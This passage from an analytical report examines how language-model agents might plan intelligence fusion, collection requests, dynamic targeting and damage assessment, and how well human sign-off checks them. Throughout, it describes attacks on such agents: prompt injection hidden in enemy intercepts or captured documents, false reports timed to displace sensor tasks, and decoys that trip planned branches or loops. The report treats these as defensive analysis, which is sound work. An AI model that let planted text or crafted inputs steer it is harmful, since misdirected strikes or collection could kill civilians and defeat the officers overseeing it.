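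The most common objection is that a military officer still makes the final decision. She compares this officer to a prosecutor who receives only part of a police file. The file shows that someone resembling the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but a police officer has left out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the police officer's choice of evidence is the main cause of the wrongful charge.

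The comparison shows that whoever selects the evidence greatly influences the decision. Whether it counts against machines in particular is less clear, because both people in the story are human and commanders have always relied on material that subordinates chose. The difference is that a court can question the police officer about the missing video and punish him. An agent's log might show every report it opened, which is more than many officers could reconstruct, but not why the agent gave one of them little weight. Davidovic's argument also isn't tested on any system, so it can't show how much judgment remains when a staff regularly checks the original reports.

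She doesn't call for a ban. She considers one unrealistic because armed forces and companies already use such agents, and she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. Her recommendations are:

- Governments should stop relying on human judgment as a main safeguard in parts of the kill chain where it can't be effective. She calls nominal sign-off there "window-dressing" that distracts from other protections.
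- Developers need new ways to test these agents, including deliberate attempts to break them and trials of people and machines working together.
- The controlling software should have guardrails and some parts that no language model interprets.
- Policy should limit how far a human judgment can be from the outcome, depending on why people wanted that judgment in the first place.

The recommendation on controlling software is close to what fixed-plan designers already build. The recommendation on sign-off is a problem for the milder view, in which the agent stops and asks a person. If the agent shows the collection manager only its own summary and an "approve" button, his approval is what Davidovic calls window-dressing. She still thinks human judgment can reduce some risks, such as errors by image-recognition software that picks targets for one-way attack weapons.

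### What the rules ask of people

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Western Journal, its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" sets no fixed amount of judgment. The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, which may change this wording.

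The directive is about weapons, so its rule on human judgment probably doesn't cover an agent that reads reports and fills in collection requests, even if the agent's output later leads to a strike.

The most important international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place in a UN group of government experts, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Davidovic quotes the group's December 2025 draft, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use of these weapons complies with international law, including the requirements to tell combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack. The text is still under negotiation, and she sees growing agreement that people may exercise this judgment before the weapon is deployed.

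The other process is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Its commission's 2025 report covers the entire life of an AI system and warns of a "potential erosion of human judgment in decisions around the use of force".

Davidovic holds that using language-model agents for data fusion is incompatible with the policies coming out of both the REAIM and UN processes. Her case is stronger for REAIM, which also covers development. The UN draft applies to lethal autonomous weapons, so it does not cover a fusion agent that advises an officer unless one already accepts that the fusion determines the strike.

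### The Chinese ship

The story of the false report about a Chinese vessel now has better sourcing than The Western Journal's attribution to the Department of War. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. No official account has confirmed the story.

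Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that during the war with Iran this spring, US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied information about a ship's manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which recipients treated like any other.

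The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the boarding. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

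The story involves no known attacker. A rule that the agent must stop when its plan no longer fits would probably not have helped, because nothing in the published sequence of events required the chatbot to change its plan. It misidentified the cargo, and a person passed the error on. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a standard format makes a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's finding.

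The case partly supports Davidovic, since the chatbot's fusion of the sources came close to deciding the outcome, and the people who prepared the boarding were reasoning from its output. But it also shows that human judgment can still be effective late in the process if someone has time to check what the finished report is based on, though these officials had very little time left.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds background from CNN's sources. Several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials described pressure to produce intelligence faster. Different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. One source saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

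### How good a check people are

These remarks suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, but as testimony they don't show how common it is. The Western Journal repeats a graver example from Bloomberg, in which officials said Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-enabled targeting platform, among the causes of the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Outdated intelligence and flawed imagery also contributed. UN investigators put the dead at 157, most of them children.

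Frequent approvals encourage the same habit. Suppose agents send a collection manager 60 requests per shift, and one in 200 rests on a false or hostile report. If he approves everything unread, he will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. He will approve a bad request only about once in three shifts, and he may not find out when he does. Reading each request properly, at four minutes apiece, would take four hours per shift. These figures are invented, but the incentive is the same whenever bad requests are rare.

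Xiang and colleagues suggest a way to ask people for approval less often. Designers usually reserve approval for high-risk actions, but Xiang and colleagues consider ambiguity the more fundamental reason to involve a person. They also note that people often follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without verifying it, so a person may approve an action without checking it.

People also read the same false data as the agent. The probability that a deception gets past both is

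P(both fooled) = P(agent fooled) × P(person fooled, given that the agent was)

A manager who reads the same intercept as the agent will probably find it convincing for the same reasons. If the agent and the manager each fell for one deception in five, independently, 4 per cent would fool both. If the manager instead accepts four in five of the messages that fooled the agent, the figure is 16 per cent. His review is more useful if he also looks at something the agent hasn't used, such as a radar image of Site B.

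A person is much better than the model at catching prompt injection. A fake system notice in the middle of an enemy radio message would look absurd to an analyst who could see it. But attackers can hide instructions in white or tiny type, so when the agent stops for a decision, it should show the analyst the exact text the model received as well as the original page.

Human analysts also make mistakes when they work without AI. In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, cited an analysis of civilian casualties that US forces had caused in Afghanistan, according to The Western Journal. Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the cases in the analysis. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, told the Daily Caller News Foundation in an article carried by The Western Journal that bad map information led US forces to bomb the Chinese embassy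 in Belgrade in the 1990s.

People are also slow, and sometimes nobody answers, so an agent that can only hand a task back needs a default. For a strike, the natural default is not to strike, although delay can be dangerous if the target is an air-defence battery and friendly aircraft are approaching. For a collection request, the agent could leave the existing coverage in place. In the battery example, that keeps the satellite on Site A until the manager returns, which is a mistake if the intercept was true but correct if it was a deception.

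## Which reporting and intelligence tasks need new steps midway

Leaving the satellite on Site A until a person returns does little harm if it happens once a month but a lot if it happens every hour. The dispute over fixed plans therefore depends partly on how much staff work needs a step that nobody planned in advance. I know of no published count, so we have to sort tasks by reasoning about what each one involves. A useful test is whether a planner who knows the request and the tools, but has read none of the incoming material, could write down every step.

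### Work whose steps are known beforehand

A spot report is a short message about something a person has just seen. The Army's usual format covers size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. An agent that turns a phone call into this format uses the caller's words only to fill in those six fields, so the call changes the values in the plan but not the steps. If the caller leaves out the location, the agent has to ask for it, but any planner would foresee this and could include the question in the original plan.

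The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, which embeds with military units to build AI tools, made the spot-report agent mentioned earlier for the White House's FIFA World Cup task force. That agent cut the work from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. According to MeriTalk, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the GenAI team, said that another agent, built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. These are the military's own figures, which Hetrick gave at an industry summit. They come without an error rate, and it is unclear whether they include the time a person spends checking the result.

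The saving on spot reports is what one would expect from a task with fixed steps. The cyber workflow is harder to classify because Hetrick's account doesn't identify it. If the soldiers were copying scan results into a compliance form, the steps would be the same each time. If they were tracing an intruder, they would use the log from one computer to decide which to examine next. A job that takes 100 hours may well include both kinds of work.

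A weekly summary uses the same headings and sources every week. The number of reports varies, but a program can repeat its reading step for each one without changing its plan. Choosing what to include takes judgment, and the model that reads the reports can return its choices as a value. An officer who notices something odd while writing might investigate it, which would add a step, but he could also note it for an analyst.

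Briefing preparation is similar. The agent collects each section's latest estimate, puts it into a standard set of slides and marks whatever is missing. Surprises tend to come during the briefing, for example when the commander asks why a bridge has closed. Answering takes new steps, but the commander is a trusted user making a new request, so the planner can write a new plan from the question alone.

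Logistics status reports are mostly arithmetic. The agent adds up fuel, ammunition and spare parts, compares the totals with set levels, and flags or requests whatever is short. The report doesn't require the agent to find out why a unit burned twice its usual fuel, which is an open-ended task. But a fixed plan doesn't solve every security problem. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments for Broadcom, warned at the same summit that an AI system could combine properly protected maintenance, supply and deployment data into an assessment of which units are vulnerable. That assessment could be more sensitive than any of its sources, even if every step was authorised.

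Some office work consists almost entirely of choosing among procedures that officials have already written. For example, the Army's Staff Sgt. Star chatbot uses a curated set of approved procedures to tell recruiters which waiver an applicant's history requires and how to process it.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines a conceptual design, not yet prototyped, for AI agents in the Brazilian armed forces. Agents would have the most freedom to search and compile data in administrative work, and would be limited to alerts and suggestions near weapons. That makes sense as a way to limit harm. But if this section sorts tasks correctly, agents would have less freedom in tasks that more often require a change of plan.

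### Data fusion, level by level

Intelligence fusion looks like the opposite case, but parts of it are as routine as a spot report. The standard description is the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence committee whose data fusion group created it. In 2004, Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, described five levels:

- Level 0 estimates signals and features, such as radar pulses or the brightness of pixels.
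- Level 1 estimates single objects, including what they are, where they are and how they are moving.
- Level 2 estimates relationships among objects, such as which vehicles belong to one unit.
- Level 3 estimates impact, meaning what the situation could do to one's own forces and goals.
- Level 4 adjusts the process itself, for example by asking a sensor for more data.

The levels are types of work, and a system can run them in any order.

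**Combining observations of one object.** Levels 0 and 1 fit a fixed plan well. Ordinary software can decide whether two reports describe the same thing by dividing the distance between them by their combined error:

*d* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

*x*₁ and *x*₂ are the reported positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Suppose an old report of the battery has a typical error of 300 metres and a new one has 400, so the combined error is 500 metres. If the reports are 600 metres apart, *d* is 1.2 and they probably describe the same place. If they are 9 kilometres apart, *d* is 18, and either the battery has moved, there are two batteries, or one report is wrong.

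A planner can write a branch for each explanation of a contradiction, but the agent still has to choose among them. Llinas and colleagues distinguish *belief revision*, which corrects an estimate of a given moment, from *belief update*, which changes the estimate because the world has changed since then. They consider it an open problem to decide which one a contradiction requires when several systems share findings.

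They also question the traditional rule that new information takes priority over old. When unreliable sources report on the same situation at different times, the order in which their reports arrive has nothing to do with importance. They favour keeping every report, including conflicting ones, and treating a consistent subset as the current best picture. If a later report discredits the intercept about Site B, the system can then restore its belief in Site A.

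The battery program from earlier sections does not follow this advice. It retrieves the five newest reports and asks for the latest reported position, so the enemy can determine the answer by supplying the newest report. Without any replanning, a better fixed plan could retrieve reports from the whole week and keep the conflicting positions side by side.

Situation assessment (Level 2) may need new steps midway, depending on whether the staff is looking for a known pattern. If analysts know that a certain type of battery has one radar, one command vehicle and four launchers within a few kilometres, a program can check how much of that pattern is present. Llinas and colleagues call this detection and describe it as largely deductive. The system compares incoming data with templates analysts prepared earlier.

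Discovering a pattern that nobody has described takes a series of searches that no planner can write in advance, because each search depends on what the last one found. In their example, an analyst searches contacts, payments and associates for signs of a terrorist cell. He forms a guess that explains the connections, turns it into a general model and tests the model on other cases. After those tests, it becomes a template that can detect similar cells automatically. The tools of 2004 needed an analyst at nearly every step. Today's models could do much more of the searching, but they would have to replan as they went.

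The same paper suggests limiting the risk by running discovery separately from the live system and adding a new pattern to live detection only after someone has validated it. In this report's terms, discovery produces a better fixed plan for the next run. If the discovery agent can only search the staff's own database, a hostile document can mislead it or waste its time but can't make it send anything out. The enemy could still plant a false pattern, so the validation has to be a real check.

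**Estimating threat.** Steinberg, a co-author of the 2004 paper, also places analyzing courses of action and predicting outcomes at Level 3. A program can do part of this by calculation, using the battery's position and its missiles' range to list the flight routes at risk. Deciding which of the enemy courses of action the staff has prepared best fits the evidence is a branch choice.

The plan needs new steps when a finding changes the question. If the launchers are on a train, their range from the rail yard hardly matters, and the commander needs to know where they will be unloaded. A program written to calculate ranges would give the commander a correct answer that he can't use.

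**Retasking sensors.** Any level can turn out to need more information. Llinas and colleagues call this demand a "service request" and propose that a manager above the levels weigh competing requests. The levels could keep sending each other requests indefinitely, so the system also needs a stopping rule, such as a minimum value that another round must add. Kaer's repair budget is a similar but cruder limit.

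At Level 4, where replanning seems most natural, whether an agent needs a new step depends on whether it is still trying to answer the same question. If its plan already ends in a collection request, changing the place or the sensor on the form is only a value change or a branch choice. This holds even if the agent tasks sensors without going back to the operator, as Davidovic expects fusion agents to do.

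### How collection managers change their minds

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the military intelligence process as iterative because the environment keeps changing. The Army breaks each of the commander's questions into smaller ones until a sensor can answer them. The definitions below follow *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025), an article from the Center for Army Lessons Learned. The battery examples are invented.

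| Layer | What it is | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority intelligence requirement | A key question behind the commander's decisions | Can the battery fire on the northern air route on Thursday? |
| Indicator | Information that reflects the enemy's intention or ability to take a particular course of action | Launchers leave Site A |
| Specific information requirement | What to look for, at a given place and time | Are launchers at Site A between 04:00 and 08:00? |
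| Collection request | The tasking of a sensor | One satellite pass over Site A at 06:00 |

A fixed plan can run the bottom two layers as long as the indicators still fit what the enemy is doing. The staff also gives a question an expiry time, after which an answer is no longer useful, and a program can easily follow that rule.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01* (2014, since reissued) says the commander's critical questions should focus on predictable events or activities. Such questions suit a contingency plan. But the manual tells staffs to change the collection plan as new requirements emerge during an operation. The operations staff then issues a fragmentary order, a short order that changes part of an existing one, to give a sensor a new task or mission. So Army procedure assumes that planners can foresee many of the important questions but not all.

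Some reasons for retasking would fit on a short fixed list. In one of the manual's examples, a unit ordered to intercept enemy communications lacks equipment that can receive the signal. It tells the intelligence staff, which revises the task or asks another headquarters for help. Kaer has almost the same condition, for an instruction that needs a capability the agent lacks. The planner can act on this condition without seeing any enemy text.

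Human staffs also have trouble revising their questions. Cline and colleagues write that units struggle to adapt their priority requirements to a fast-changing enemy, and that training observers have seen requirements that were underdeveloped or rarely updated. They blame unclear responsibilities and too few people. They recommend that the fusion cell write the requirements and indicators, specialists in each type of intelligence write the specific requirements, and the collection team coordinate the work. They give no figures on how often requirements change. Still, a fixed-plan agent should be compared with a staff that also revises its questions late.

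An agent could help by noticing that an indicator no longer makes sense, even if only an officer may replace it. Writing a new specific requirement under an existing indicator is a smaller decision, so a headquarters might let an agent draft one. The commander decides whether to add a new priority requirement, whatever the agent has found.

Retasking based on a report of hostile origin needs an additional rule. When the intercept places the battery at Site B, the staff can add coverage of Site B or move coverage there from Site A. Adding coverage uses a sensor slot, while moving it may be what the enemy wants. A headquarters could let such reports prompt new collection tasks but never cancel existing ones, and ordinary software could enforce this.

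The rule works only while there are spare slots. A staff that uses nine of its twelve daily slots can add tasks in response to three false reports without dropping any planned work. A fourth would displace an existing task, so an enemy who knows the limit will send four. The choice of which task to drop then has to come from a person or a second source.

### The same fusion task under three designs

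Suppose the collection manager wants to know by morning where the battery's parts are, which air routes they threaten and what to collect next. Three reports came in overnight. A satellite image shows the radar at Site A without launchers, an intercept places the battery at Site B, and a drone crew saw launchers on railway wagons at the rail yard. The drone crew is right, but the train left before dawn.

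A fixed plan might look like this, with invented tool names:

```
reports   = search_reports(subject="air-defence battery", days=7)
sightings = []
for r in reports:
    sightings += reader("Which parts of the battery, where and when?",
                        r, answer=LIST_OF(PART, GRID_REFERENCE, TIME))
picture   = group_by_part(sightings)
routes    = routes_in_range(picture)
fill_request(place=least_certain(picture), sensor="imaging satellite")
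```

This program gives the manager more than the four-statement program did. Because it includes questions about parts and keeps conflicting sightings, he learns that the radar and the launchers have probably separated and that the sources disagree about the launchers. He also gets a list of routes and a completed collection request. But the list includes routes near the rail yard, where launchers on wagons pose little danger, and the satellite may go to Site B. The program also has no step for finding out where the train is going.

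A contingency plan could do better even if nobody had thought of this particular rail yard. The planner might write a branch for any part seen at a rail yard, port or airfield, which looks up the routes out and requests coverage further along them, so that the staff would have a sensor waiting there. Another branch could send a separate request for each part when the parts are far apart. Branches for broad categories of place cover more surprises than branches for named places, but the enemy can trigger the first branch by parking a decoy on a rail wagon.

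The contingency plan would still not cover why the radar stayed behind. The radar may be a decoy, or other launchers may be coming to join it. An analyst would check whether a neighbouring battery had recently lost its radar.

A Kaer-style system would use three agents to locate the parts, estimate the threat and prepare the request. If the locating agent finds the evidence too contradictory, it reports "result uncorroborated", and the planner can add a search of other imagery to its original plan. That search might show that the launchers have left both sites. As with Site B earlier, though, the planner never learns that a railway is involved.

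A more basic problem arises if the locating agent succeeds, because the planner doesn't receive successful results. In intelligence work, an important surprise, such as finding the launchers on a train, is often a good answer to the original question.

The Army's indicators suggest a remedy, although nobody appears to have tested it. A staff could let agents report any of, say, ten indicators written in advance, such as "parts have separated" or "unit is moving by rail". Each report would carry about 3.3 bits, slightly less than a single Kaer condition, and the planner could tell from it what kind of step to add. The enemy could fake an indicator, just as he can to fool human analysts watching for the same ones. The staff would again have to foresee which kinds of news matter, though not how to respond to each.

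### Sorting the tasks

Most of the tasks above need no new steps, which favours fixed plans. But that count is a poor guide to how often an agent will get stuck, because longer tasks have more points at which something unexpected can happen. If each step has a 3 per cent chance of revealing the need for an unplanned one, independently of the others, a ten-step task will need at least one unplanned step in 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, of runs. With 40 steps, the figure is about 70 per cent. The 3 per cent is invented, and real rates would differ from task to task.

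The number of tasks also doesn't measure their importance. A headquarters may write hundreds of spot reports for each new pattern it discovers, and the discovery may matter more than all the reports combined. The judgments below are based on analysis rather than measurement, and they assume narrow tools and a request that states the question clearly.

| Task | What incoming information usually does | When it calls for a new step | Verdict |
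|---|---|---|---|
| Spot report | Fills blanks | Almost never | Fixed plan |
| Weekly summary | Fills blanks | An oddity needs investigating | Fixed plan that flags oddities |
| Briefing preparation | Fills blanks | The commander asks a question | Fixed plan, with a fresh one for each question |
| Recruiting policy question | Selects a procedure | No approved procedure fits | Contingency plan |
| Logistics status | Fills blanks, triggers set requests | Someone must explain a shortage | Fixed plan with a few branches |
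| Combining observations of one object | Fills blanks, selects an explanation | No listed explanation fits | Fixed plan that keeps conflicting reports |
| Detecting a known pattern | Matches or fails to match a template | The enemy changes his pattern | Contingency plan |
| Discovering a new pattern | Determines the next search | Throughout | Replanning, away from live operations |
| Estimating threat | Fills blanks, selects an enemy course of action | The finding changes the question | Contingency plan, with a person watching for new questions |
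| Retasking a sensor for an existing question | Changes the place, time or sensor | The listed sensors can't answer it | Contingency plan or fixed-list reports |
| Writing a new priority requirement | Changes the question itself | Always | The commander decides; an agent may draft |

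## How far dynamic targeting and damage assessment fit a fixed plan

Much of targeting may fit a fixed plan, even though mobile targets appear without warning and may leave within minutes. The published doctrine describes a fairly scripted process. Staffs write most strikes into a plan days ahead, prepare responses to many foreseeable surprises, and handle the rest with a standard sequence of six steps. The work is often more open-ended after the strike, when someone has to judge whether the target can still function.

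ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which covers the detailed procedures, is marked for restricted distribution. Outsiders can therefore match agent designs to the main steps of targeting, but not to the procedures within each step.

### A plan written three days ahead

Most planned air strikes come from an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft, weapons and targets for one day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the six-stage cycle that produces and carries out each order:

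1. Objectives, effects and guidance. The air commander turns the joint force commander's priorities into tasks.
2. Target development. Each part of the force nominates targets, and the air commander's staff merges them into one draft priority list.
3. Weaponeering and allocation. Specialists estimate what each weapon would do to each target, and planners assign aircraft.
4. Production and dissemination. The staff writes the order and sends it out with instructions on airspace and air defence.
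5. Execution. Units plan and fly their missions, and the air commander can redirect them.
6. Assessment. Every level of the force reports what the missions achieved.

The publication's sample timetable starts 72 hours before the first aircraft flies, so several orders overlap. On Monday, for example, the headquarters carries out Monday's order, writes Tuesday's, chooses targets for Wednesday's and considers guidance for Thursday's, while assessing the results of earlier missions.

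A tasking order resembles a fixed plan because its authors commit to targets and aircraft before the day's events. But they first read a great deal of intelligence, some of which the enemy may have shaped. People vet each proposed target against the commander's guidance and the law of war, which amounts to endorsement. An agent that had to plan before reading anything untrusted couldn't choose the targets, but it could help carry out an order that people had already approved, because that order could serve as its trusted request.

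The doctrine also limits who may change the plan. The air commander can redirect aircraft under his tactical control, but needs the supported commander's approval to redirect aircraft that directly support another part of the force. Ordinary software could enforce such a rule on an agent's proposals.

### Four classes of target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting by timing into deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets (scheduled or on-call), and dynamic targeting, which deals with targets of opportunity (unscheduled or unanticipated). According to the LeMay Center's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), dynamic targeting applies to targets that staffs identify too late for the deliberate process, usually after producing the tasking order.

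In the table below, the definitions come from the joint publication. The battery examples are invented, and the last column is analysis.

| Class | Definition | Battery example | Closest agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Planned for a specific time | The battery is at Site A, and an aircraft will strike it at 06:00 | Fixed plan |
| On-call | Planned, but without a set time | Aircraft wait with a plan ready until a sensor finds the battery at Site A or Site B | Contingency plan |
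| Unscheduled | Known and on a target list, but not in the current plan | The battery ranked too low for today's order, then begins to threaten a flight route | Contingency plan with a rule for diverting aircraft |
| Unanticipated | Unknown, or not expected in the area | A second battery that nobody knew about appears at the rail yard | Standard procedure, with new steps inside it |

The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* used "unplanned" for the targets that the 2018 edition calls "unscheduled". The newer term is more accurate, since these targets are already on the staff's list and just aren't in the day's plan. The Air Force's own targeting publication, from November 2021, was still current in April 2026, according to the LeMay Center.

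Staffs plan actions against on-call targets through deliberate targeting and normally carry them out through dynamic targeting once the targets appear.

Staffs can often anticipate the most urgent targets. A time-sensitive target is one that poses an immediate danger or offers a valuable but brief opportunity, and the joint force commander may divert sensors and weapons from other work to engage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect staffs to anticipate these targets fully and plan for them. They describe such targets as normally "known but not located", with mobile ballistic missiles as the example. Commanders are supposed to coordinate and rehearse the response before anyone has located the target.

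This weakens the argument that speed requires free replanning. Writing a branch takes time, so staffs want it already written when minutes matter. But doctrine describes how staffs should work, so it is weak evidence of how many targets in a real campaign are complete surprises.

### Find, fix and track

Dynamic targeting has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), which the Air Force also calls the kill chain. Planned targets go through the same steps, but mainly to confirm, change or cancel earlier decisions. Find, fix, track and assess rely heavily on sensors and intelligence, while target and engage rely more on people, forces and decisions. Most untrusted data therefore enters in the first three steps and the last.

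In the find step, a sensor detects something that might be a target. The detection may come from an aircraft's targeting pod, a warning that an enemy radar is switched on, or a special operations team on the ground. The enemy can shape all of these with decoys, false transmissions or silence. The staff then sorts the detection into one of five categories, each with its own follow-up:

| What the staff decides | What happens next |
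|---|---|
| Potential target that needs dynamic targeting | Share it with the other commands, then fix, track and target it |
| Potential target that can wait | Pass it to deliberate targeting |
| Target that existing plans already cover | Confirm the planned action, or divert, change or cancel the mission |
| Unknown | Keep looking |
| Not a target | Discard it, or add it to the no-strike list |

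A planner could write all five branches before any sensor report arrived, and a reader that returned only the category would pass on at most 2.3 bits of information. But the instruction to keep looking would require new steps, because what to try next depends on what made the object hard to identify.

In the fix step, staff officers confirm what the object is and exactly where it is. They focus more sensors on it, combine the results and estimate how long it will remain vulnerable. The location and the time window are values. Identification is a branch choice, since the object either meets the standard for positive identification or it doesn't.

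The joint publication bases positive identification on the target's observable characteristics. Its list includes visual recognition, electronic warfare equipment and systems that distinguish friend from foe, but not intercepted messages. An agent that followed this list would read little hostile text when identifying a target, although a model that interprets images can also read words painted on a roof. A good decoy could still deceive the agent by looking like the real vehicle to its sensors.

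Contradictory evidence causes most of the problems at this step. A plan could cover a battery that has split up, but it would be less likely to cover a school emitting a signal that matches the battery's radar. Finding out what is there might require calling a local partner or searching old reporting on the building, and a standard plan includes neither step.

Tracking mostly changes values. A sensor follows the target, and the staff updates the target's position and the time left to strike it. If the sensor loses the target, the staff returns to the fix step, or perhaps the find step. A planner can write this as a loop with a limit on attempts. The enemy can break the track by driving into a tunnel, then exploit the loop by sending a similar vehicle out the other end. The program would then reacquire the wrong vehicle without any change to its steps. Choosing another sensor for the same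 target is a branch choice, as with collection requests.

### Target and engage

The target step involves the most work and relies mostly on information from the staff's own side. Officers check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate harm to civilians, find out which aircraft and weapons are available, clear the airspace and assess the risk. They then compare ways of striking the target, pick one and request the sensor coverage needed to assess the result. An enemy can't easily add text to a no-strike list, but every check uses the identity and location from earlier steps, so even a perfect legal review won't protect anyone if the coordinates are wrong.

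A program can handle most of these checks. A model checker such as CaMeLoT could verify that every path to a strike recommendation includes each check. If a check fails, the program switches to another weapon or a later time, and the planner can write both branches in advance.

In a doctrinal example similar to the battery, a headquarters learns of a new surface-to-air missile threat near a mission supporting ground troops, and the officer directing current operations decides that an available Army missile is the quickest response. An agent could rank the available weapons and propose that missile. But sometimes the only good option will be one that nobody listed, such as moving a refuelling aircraft or asking a neighbouring command for permission to fire across a boundary.

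Striking a new target may also use an aircraft needed for another target. The officer is supposed to advise the commander on this tradeoff, including the consequences of doing nothing. If an agent proposed diversions automatically, an enemy could use false targets to draw aircraft away from real ones.

Few choices remain by the engage step. Someone transmits the order, the crew receives and understands it, and the controlling headquarters monitors the strike. Identification continues throughout, because a bus may drive into the area or the target may turn out to be an ambulance. The plan should handle such news with two branches, continue or stop. Anything the plan doesn't cover should lead to a stop, so an agent has no good reason to add steps here. There is also a separate policy argument for leaving the decision to people.

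Special operations forces use a variant of the process that fits a fixed plan much less well. They find, fix and "finish" a target, then exploit, analyze and disseminate the information they collect there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that exploitation and analysis are often the main effort, because captured material supplies leads to other people in the network. Every raid can therefore create steps that nobody could have planned beforehand. The captured material is also full of text that the enemy wrote or could have planted, so the documents that most require an agent to replan would also expose it most to prompt injection.

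### What the Air Force tested in DASH

The Air Force has tested software for some of these decisions in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, companies and a military coding team build tools for one type of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat, then use the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

The April 2025 sprint dealt with which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permitted and desirable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes two rounds, in which battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the machines produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with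 human error". Because the round with existing tools came first, practice may account for part of the gain.

Later that summer, DASH 2 tested software that recommends weapons for identified targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than anyone could read during a battle.

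In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, said the software produced ten courses of action in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But he said not all of the software's options were workable. In his example, it could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud that would blind the weapon.

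DASH 3, in autumn 2025, covered whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that American, Canadian and British operators took part with seven development teams. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators considered 48 per cent of the people's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best software. This compares the best machine with typical people, so it overstates the gap between average software and average crews. One officer who used the tools called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

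| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Possible actions against an entity | Weapon for a target | Full course of action |
| Time, people alone | Baseline round | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | One-seventh of baseline, people using the tools | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality | Errors about equal | Accuracy about equal, some options unworkable | 48% valid for people, 97% for the best software |

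None of the accounts of the three 2025 sprints mentions deceptive inputs, such as a decoy, a false track or a hostile message. The organisers may have included some without saying so, but the published numbers measure speed and quality on information the software could apparently take as true. In DASH 3, people introduced even the weather by hand, announcing events such as airfield closures. A test of deception could add false targets to some scenarios and count how often people and machines recommend striking them.

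A larger experiment in May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, combined several decisions (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Col. John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop (2026) that early trends showed a significant acceleration (relayed in Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*), but the data analysis was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on a further sprint in September. Linking tools brings the tests closer to a real kill chain, but a false target that one tool accepts can then pass to the next as an established fact, so deception matters more in these trials than in the single-decision ones.

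In the sprints, the tools took one defined problem and returned a set of options, which a single step in a fixed program could do. They didn't decide which step came next. Ohlund's case for generating many courses of action, of which crews carry out only some, is close to the argument for writing branches in advance. If software can produce a complete course of action in under a minute, a staff whose plan fails can ask for a new one almost as quickly as an agent could revise the old one. This last point is an inference, because the trials don't compare the two approaches.

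### Physical damage and the re-attack branch

The assess step begins battle-damage assessment (BDA), the estimate of what an attack did to its target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into three phases:

| Phase | Question | Usual evidence | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Physical damage | What did the weapon do to the part it hit? | Often a single source, such as cockpit video | 1–2 hours after the information arrives |
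| II. Functional damage | Can the target still do its job, and how long would repairs take? | All available intelligence | 4–6 hours after the information arrives |
| III. Target system | What has this done to the wider system? | Phase I and II reports plus other intelligence | Daily |

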